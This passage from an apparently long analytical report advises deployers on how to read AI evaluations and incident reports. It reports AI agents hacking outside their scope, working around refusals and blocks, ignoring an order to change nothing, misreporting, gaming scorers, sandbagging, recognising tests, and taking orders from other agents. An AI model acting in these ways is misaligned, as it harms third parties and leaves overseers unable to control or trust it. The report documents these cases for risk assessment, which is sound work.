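| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are more than enough to establish that the model has the ability, but they are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

The running times show how much elicitation matters. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have counted at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs as failures. In other work, AISI found that letting an agent use more compute changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and the apparent speed of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore have done better with a larger compute budget.

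Expert opinion about what a model can't do is a poor substitute for testing it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

AISI describes the results as a minimum estimate of the models' capabilities. That is right for this network, but some test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI admitted that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, warned against treating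 the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Developers often report capability results by stating whether a model has reached a set threshold. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the first of its two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, but not the second. Test results can be enough to show that a model has reached a threshold, but concluding that it hasn't also requires assuming that the testers drew out the best it could do.

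A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being detected. Because OpenAI told it to evade them, this is evidence that Astra can sandbag undetected, but not that it tends to. Still, the result weakens any argument that a low score must be genuine because a monitor would have caught sandbagging.

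### Same name, different model

A product name can cover several versions of a model. AISI first found that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version, which Anthropic also supplied to partners, completed it in six of ten. A buyer who had read only the first result could have received the later version. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish whether the later version was better.

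Developers sometimes don't run every test on every version of a model. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card*, a summary by a service that tracks policy documents, explains that OpenAI generally used GPT-5.5's results as a proxy for GPT-5.5 Pro's. OpenAI tested the Pro setting separately only where it thought the setting could materially affect risk. This saves effort and is often reasonable. It is least convincing for abilities that improve with more computing, because a model that fails a dangerous-capability test may pass it under a setting that lets it work longer.

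Further training of a model by its users breaks the second premise more thoroughly.

### Adding tools to a chatbot

In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two weaknesses CAISI found that, under some conditions, could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

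CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's protections made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. It then combined the weaknesses with agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants text that redirects an agent when the agent reads it. The combined attack worked about half the time.

Testers could not have found this failure by testing the same model in a chat window, where it has no computer to lose control of and no logged-in session to steal. They might have recorded a perfect score, but only because the failure was impossible there.

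The same is true of unauthorised payments. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software, using ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions to provoke mistakes. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions about when the agent must stop and ask the user.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
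|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates will probably be lower in ordinary office work. The tests still show the effect of the policy, since removing it made Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions about five times as high. A company that builds its own scaffold around a model and leaves out the developer's instructions should rely on the results without the policy.

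An agent that reads documents from strangers also faces attacks that a chatbot rarely faces. A fraudster can hide instructions in an invoice, and can send 15 invoices almost as easily as one. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, estimated for OpenAI that the chance of at least one of 15 such attacks succeeding was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on.

Internet access can also make a test result hard to transfer. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. It left the internet on in a July 2026 exercise that ran seven models a total of 122 times on two ranges. OpenAI explains that AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. Some agents used the connection to act outside the simulated networks, which they could not have done in a test without internet access.

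### When alignment tests disagree

OpenAI concluded in its system card that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Less than four weeks later, AISI published a test in which Astra went out of scope far more often than Sol.

| Tester | Behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tries to get round a second model that blocked its command | 5% | 0% |
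| OpenAI | Looks for a way past a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI | Attacks a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI | Completes a simulated attack outside the scope of its task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have trained on them. The third test used extremely hard hacking problems. In the software around each problem, OpenAI planted an easier target where the model could find the answer without solving the problem. OpenAI designed this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July. Astra never attacked the planted targets, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time.

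These results are good, but they cover narrow situations. The third test covered only two planted targets. OpenAI revised the card six days after publishing it to emphasise that a zero in these tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every boundary elsewhere.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation that included parts of the internet. AISI counted completed supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems rely on. GPT-5.5 completed none, while Astra occasionally completed one against a simulated outside target even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

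Part of the gap between Astra and Sol may come from ability. A model completes an attack only if it both attempts one and succeeds, so

completion rate = attempt rate × success rate per attempt.

Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, an invented figure. If Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97.3%, their completion rates would be 6.3% and 29.2%, even though both had the same tendency to attack. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the older models, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Both ability and tendency matter to a deployer, because a more capable model does more damage with the same bad tendency.

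Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The invoice company could easily create the same problem if its approval system sends a default answer when nobody is available to respond, so the default should be a refusal.

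OpenAI ran the tests in the table without its system-level safeguards, and AISI switched off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block harmful cyber activity, so neither set of tests measures the product that customers use. Testing without safeguards is the right way to learn about the model's own tendencies. To predict what would happen in a deployment, a tester also needs to know how often the safeguards would stop the model.

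OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave on more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff, and found about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than with Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objects that counting flags in everyday tasks can't support a broad claim that a model is aligned. The objection is strong against claims about rare, high-stakes situations, which everyday tasks seldom contain, but weaker against predictions of how the agent will behave in everyday tasks. But OpenAI's staff are not typical customers, and the company treats the simulation mainly as evidence about internal use.

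In these tests, Astra was better than Sol at respecting an explicit block and at careful office work, but worse in long hacking tasks with simulated outsiders to attack. A single alignment score would hide these differences. The invoice company can give most weight to the office tests, as long as its agent has no hacking tools and no reason to look for them.

### What evaluation awareness does to a clean result

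Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model only has to respond differently to the features that tests have in common, which need not involve consciousness. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied evaluation awareness with OpenAI in 2025. In one experimental training run, a model's written reasoning went from mentioning a test 2% of the time to 20.6%. They also found causal evidence that covert rule-breaking became less common with such awareness and more common without it.

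This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will produce misleadingly clean results. If it recognises a share r of the tests, and misbehaves at a rate q when it doesn't recognise one, then

observed rate = (1 − r) × q.

Suppose the model recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. It would then misbehave in 2% of all test runs but in 10% of real use, assuming it never mistakes real use for a test.

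Test awareness also reduces the value of running many trials. If the model recognised 90% of the 1,000 clean trials in the earlier example as tests, only 100 were informative, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognised all of them, the trials set no upper limit.

Newer measurements suggest that the problem has grown. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. It also found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the model didn't always put into words. Apollo Research and OpenAI's measure missed any awareness that the model they tested didn't write down, so their 20.6% figure is best read as a minimum for that model.

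It would not be reassuring if models remarked less often that they were being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier Anthropic system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that later models would get better at recognising tests but mention it less, partly because it would be too obvious to need saying. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness in that model. It adds that the AI systems judging the results came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

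Disguising a test is difficult. When AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform, the agent named the institute and identified one of the human operators, despite some initial countermeasures.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that takes a simulation for a game may do things that it wouldn't do to real people. AISI said the main limitation of its supply-chain results was that Astra might have behaved differently after spotting signs of a simulation. A model may also mistake real people for simulated ones. In AISI's July exercise, a model acted against real people, and AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that they were real, according to its technical report as quoted by Willison. A model's belief that it was in a test is therefore a poor excuse for a bad result, since a model that makes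 this mistake in a test may make it at work.

Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from real work, as OpenAI did with its staff's programming tasks. They can also search the model's reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, and report the results with and without the runs where those signs appear. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour in its simulation by reading the model's reasoning, and it found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. As models get better at this, a transcript without signs of misbehaviour becomes weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

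### How long a result stays valid

In December 2025, AISI reported some early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, AISI reported that every model it tested had tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) explains that AISI counted as cheating any out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action that a model took to reach the goal, and that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. The reports cover different tests, so they don't measure a change in any one model, but they show how quickly a general statement such as "current models don't do this" can go out of date.

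Results about what AI in general can do become outdated fastest. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

A result for one fixed model stays valid longer, but it can still become outdated if someone finds a better way to use the model or gives it new tools. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing again before launch whenever further training or access to new tools could increase the risk, and repeating the whole assessment after a large change. They suggest judging the size of a change by the amount of extra training or by the improvement on important benchmarks. Neither measure would change if the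 agent were connected to a bank account, so a developer also has to check what the agent can access.

Companies' policies have set different thresholds for repeating evaluations. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

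OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also covered changes in how the company deploys an existing model. For example, the company had to reassess a model if significant new features meant that the earlier report on it no longer reasonably applied. For agents, this trigger is better than one based on a multiple of computing power, because their risks can rise sharply without any new training. However, the company has to judge whether the old report still applies, and a multiple of computing power is harder to dispute, so a good policy would use both triggers.

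The EU's Code of Practice allows some results to carry over to a new model. Developers must normally use independent outside evaluators, but need not do so for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm, and know of no difference in the new model's design, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that would raise the risk.

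This spares developers from repeating expensive tests on minor updates. But benchmark scores measure ability, and a less capable model can have worse tendencies. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. The condition about tendencies should catch such a difference if someone tests for it, but a developer that runs only the benchmarks might truthfully say it knows of none.

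Anthropic used a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5. It judged the model's alignment risk to be very low partly because it had already made that judgement about Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, and had found no new concerning tendencies in Opus 5. Soon afterwards, in the system card for two newer models, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because reports of incidents during cyber evaluations had made it less certain. Developers need to track which assessments rely on earlier ones so that they can update them when the earlier ones change.

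The invoice company can keep a few tests of its own and run them on a copy of its accounts. It might leave a payroll login within the agent's reach, set a deadline that the agent can meet only by exceeding its spending limit, and hide an instruction in a supplier's email. It should repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model or the company adds a tool or rewrites the agent's instructions. If it records the model version and settings each time, it will know which old results still apply.

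## Incident reports as evidence about agents

Incident reports about AI agents are similar evidence to the case reports doctors publish when a patient reacts to a drug in a way that nobody has described before. One well-documented case shows that the reaction can happen, but not how many patients will have it. Similarly, one well-documented incident in which an agent broke into a stranger's computer without being asked shows that agents can do this outside simulations. Estimating how often they do it also requires a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong.

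In *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that two disclosures from July 2026 didn't establish a pattern across the industry, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

A good report also explains what caused the incident, and different causes call for different decisions. Suppose the invoice agent pays from the payroll account. If the model tends to ignore limits, the company needs another model. If the scaffold dropped the instruction setting the limit, the company can keep the model and repair the software. If the bank login should never have given access to the payroll account, the company has to narrow the agent's permissions. And if an alert went to an inbox that nobody reads, the company needs better supervision or fewer unattended payments.

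### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a programming agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no more changes. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data.

Lemkin discovered the loss while working with the agent and published screenshots. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and apologised. No outside body investigated, but the account is fairly strong because the company didn't dispute it despite having good reason to do so.

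### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest and best-documented case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, although they could install software through an internal service.

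Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents had turned the installation service into a message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the others on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

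The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped data there would reveal how their scorer worked. Many of them had problems with no intended solution. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but their reasoning shows that they expected a scoring program to read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

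OpenAI emphasises agents' attempts to look up answers, while Wijk and colleagues consider agents' wish to understand the scorer more important than their stealing answers. A developer that blames leaked answers might just hide them better, which would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected it with Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been. Axios (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI says one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden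 internet access in late May.

The independent report is valuable but limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists both among the questions METR thinks a full investigation should answer.

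The investigators also had more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They found its judgement unreliable and sometimes too charitable to the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out deception. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. The report is therefore strong evidence of what happened and in what order, but weaker evidence of why the agents acted as they did.

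### The Medicare portal

Agents on ExploitGym were told to hack something, an instruction most deployed agents never receive. The Australian case, by contrast, began with a research question about public spending on medicine.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages released in November 2026. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusals. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server.

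OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

Nobody in Australia had noticed the breach. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI didn't email the portal's operator until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and it used an address meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

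The government opened a forensic investigation, and it and the company agree on the main facts despite their opposing interests. The damage was small, but this case is more relevant to most deployers than the Hugging Face case. Agents commonly run into refusals while looking for a figure, as the invoice agent would if a supplier's website denied it access to a bill.

### Three organisations reached by Anthropic's models

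After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three. In each, a model had to break into a fictional target inside a simulation and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs some of Anthropic's tests.

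| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised this in all four runs, but didn't stop for that reason |
| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
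| An internal research model | Broke into one company's online application | Stopped |

The newest model behaved best. Anthropic rightly warns against concluding much from this, because the models faced different situations and nobody ran a controlled comparison.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic did the review with Irregular, and was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published its findings. Until an independent review appears, the account depends on companies that were partly responsible for the mistake.

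### India's disclosure and a case from ordinary use

On 15 October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI companies had told it about agents that reached the live systems of several Indian organisations "during research and evaluation activity". Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the agents read business records, including personal data, using passwords and settings that the organisations had left exposed. None of the organisations had detected the access.

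The same advisory covers criminals who used agents to attack Indian companies for money. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) separates these attacks from cases where agents exceeded their authority. Incident counts should do the same, because an agent that follows a criminal's instructions is evidence only of misuse.

The Indian disclosure is thin evidence. Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* notes that CERT-In named no developer, model or victim and didn't say how many organisations or records were involved. The article adds that such cases don't establish that all agents will exceed their instructions. The advisory confirms that the problem extends beyond one country, but a buyer can't use it to choose between models.

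Incidents also happen to ordinary users. eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* describes an agent that found and exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system during an everyday task. The harm was trivial, but the agent was working for a customer, as the invoice agent would be. A technology lawyer quoted in the article said that the user, the developer of the software directing the agent or the developer of the model might be liable.

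### Causes in the model and around it

| Case | Model | Scaffold | Permissions | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Ignored an instruction to change nothing | Had no means of enforcing the instruction | Could delete live data | The user learned of the deletion afterwards |
| Hugging Face | Kept trying to cheat and took orders from other agents | Lacked the checks in OpenAI's products | Shared an installation service that could reach the internet | Monitors were off, and staff didn't act on early warnings |
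| Medicare | Worked around a refusal | Lacked the usual safeguards | Could use the internet | OpenAI found the breach weeks later |
| Anthropic's tests | Opus 4.7 continued against a real target | Included a prompt that wrongly ruled out internet access | Had internet access by mistake | Nobody was watching the runs live |
| India | Exceeded its task | Not disclosed | Reached live systems through exposed passwords | Developers found the access in later reviews |

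Short summaries tend to lose these distinctions. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes Anthropic's incidents to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic similarly calls them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company. A deployer that relied on the summary would check its network settings and keep the same model.

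OpenAI measured how much the scaffold contributed to the Hugging Face incident. It tested how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. If outsiders confirm this result, a company that builds its own scaffold should copy as many of those protections as it can. But it shouldn't treat the model as harmless, because the tendency remains when someone removes the protections.

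Training seems to have strengthened the tendency. In a training run that contributed to the internal model, OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common and that the training then rewarded it. The agents were also poor judges of who could give them orders. One paused because it recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, even though the agents shared a base model.

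The choice of tasks also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. An office agent can also face impossible tasks, such as paying a supplier whose account no longer exists. The company should give the agent a way to report failure and never reward it only for completed payments.

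Permissions are usually the quickest layer to fix, and fixing them works even if nobody understands the model. After the deletion, Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones, which protects customers even when a model ignores an instruction.

Supervision could also have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after improving its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour.

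### What 10 runs out of 122 can tell a deployer

None of the figures so far gives a rate of incidents, because none includes the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. AISI's *Incident Report* gives that number for the July 2026 exercise on simulated networks, in which 10 of the 122 runs contained unsanctioned actions on the live internet. That is a rate of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14%.

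In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

The overall figure combines models that behaved very differently. AISI attributes the unsanctioned actions to two models, Sol and Mythos 5, and says that Sol's came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

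| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned live actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–14% |

The intervals are also too narrow, because the usual formula assumes independent runs. One agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used, so some of the ten runs may have resulted from a single bad one.

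The 8% figure doesn't apply to normal use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately left internet access open, and the models aren't sold in that configuration. The agents had instructions to attack a network but none to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds when they had everything they needed.

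An invoice agent shares few of these conditions, so its rate is probably far lower. Nobody can say how much lower from these data.

Anthropic's review found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, although both include Mythos 5. Anthropic included every run in which a model could have obtained internet access and looked for break-ins at real organisations, whereas AISI gave every agent access and counted any unsanctioned live action. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure, but the two would give a buyer very different impressions.

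The Hugging Face attack shows the same problem within a single event. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were under 4% of the total. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. The higher figure matters more to a company that plans to run many agents at once, because if the agents can communicate, one agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others. The company therefore can't treat its agents as small, separate risks.

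### Who has to report, and how quickly

| Channel | Who reports | Main trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign its safety chapter | Serious incidents involving their models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
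| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents as defined in the law | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone who chooses to | Harm or near-harm involving AI | None |

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines, which get most of the attention. SB 53 covers death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not qualify, because it caused no injuries and little damage. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face attack would.

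Most reporting deadlines also start when someone discovers the incident. In India, organisations must report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. That rule has no effect when no victim notices, as in CERT-In's cases. Requiring the developer to report would have done more in the Medicare case, because OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach before it told anyone in Australia. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

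None of these rules would help the invoice company much, because they require reports to public authorities rather than customers, and an agent that pays the wrong supplier wouldn't trigger them. A buyer can ask for more in its contract, such as prompt notice whenever the same model or product takes an out-of-scope action, including which layer caused it.

The AI Incident Database is open to everyone and has a much broader scope. Its entry 1707, listed under *Services Australia*, collects several reports on the same event involving the Medicare portal. A company can use a database like this to find kinds of failure it hadn't thought to test for. Comparing developers by their number of entries would be misleading, because famous companies attract more coverage and an unpublicized failure inside a small business may never appear in the database.

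### Missing reports and the penalty for honesty

An incident enters the record only if it happens, someone detects it and someone reports it:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of those reported.

Affected organisations often fail to notice these incidents. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the Indian organisations and the two that Anthropic reached did not. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach might have stayed undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't written. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its records. Few developers can afford such a search, and those that don't search will have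 few incidents to report.

A common objection to disclosure is that it can discourage careful developers from looking for incidents if buyers and journalists penalize those who report more. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents, detects half of them and reports all those it detects. A second has 200, detects 5% and reports half of those. The first developer would have 50 incidents on the public record and the second would have five, despite having twice as many.

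Wijk and colleagues say they were conscious that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while setting restrictive terms, and suggested that the law should compel developers to submit to one when an incident is severe enough. Compulsory investigations would remove much of the penalty for volunteering, but they could only cover incidents that somebody has noticed.

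The objection is a good reason not to rank developers by their number of incidents, but it isn't a good reason to keep incidents secret. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which then searched 141,006 runs and found that three organisations had been broken into. The testers had not warned them, and the organisations could not have protected themselves if Anthropic had kept quiet.

Buyers can reduce the penalty for reporting incidents by asking every developer how many runs it searched, what it looked for, how soon it told the people affected and who checked its account. A developer that reports six bad runs out of 141,006 has answered the first question. One that reports no incidents and can't say where it looked has provided no evidence of safety, and buyers should treat its agent as untested for such incidents.

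## Fine-tuned variants and agents that share a base model

An incident with one agent can be a warning about other companies' agents, because many products run on the same few models. But two agents with the same base model may differ in their further training, scaffolds, tools and permissions. A company that reads about someone else's incident therefore needs to know which parts of that agent caused the failure, and which parts its own agent shares.

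### What passes from a base model to an agent

Several companies may have a hand in one agent. For the invoice agent, the chain might look like this:

1. A model developer trains the base model.
2. An accounting software firm fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as old invoices with the correct entries. This produces a fine-tuned variant.
3. The same firm builds a scaffold around the variant and adds tools for reading email and sending payments.
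4. The invoice company connects the agent to its own accounts and sets a spending limit.

| | What usually happens along the chain | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | The agent keeps most of them, and tools add more | Further training can damage an ability, or uncover one that refusals had hidden |
| Flaws in the model | They reach every agent built on it | A scaffold may block their effects, or later training may remove them |
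| Safeguards trained into the model | They travel with the weights | Further training can weaken or remove them |
| Safeguards in the developer's service, such as classifiers | They protect agents that use the service | They don't protect copies that run elsewhere |
| Test results | They describe the version that testers examined | They carry over only if later changes don't affect the behaviour in question |

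OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download, warns that businesses may need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. A company that switches from the hosted product to a downloaded model could lose those protections without noticing any difference in everyday work.

### Thirty agents and three families of models

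The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, shows how many agents depend on how few models. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that met four criteria for agency:

- Autonomy: the agent makes consequential decisions without constant input from its user.
- Goal complexity: it can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself in response to a high-level request.
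- Interaction with its environment: it can change things on a computer, and it chooses which tools to use.
- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to related tasks.

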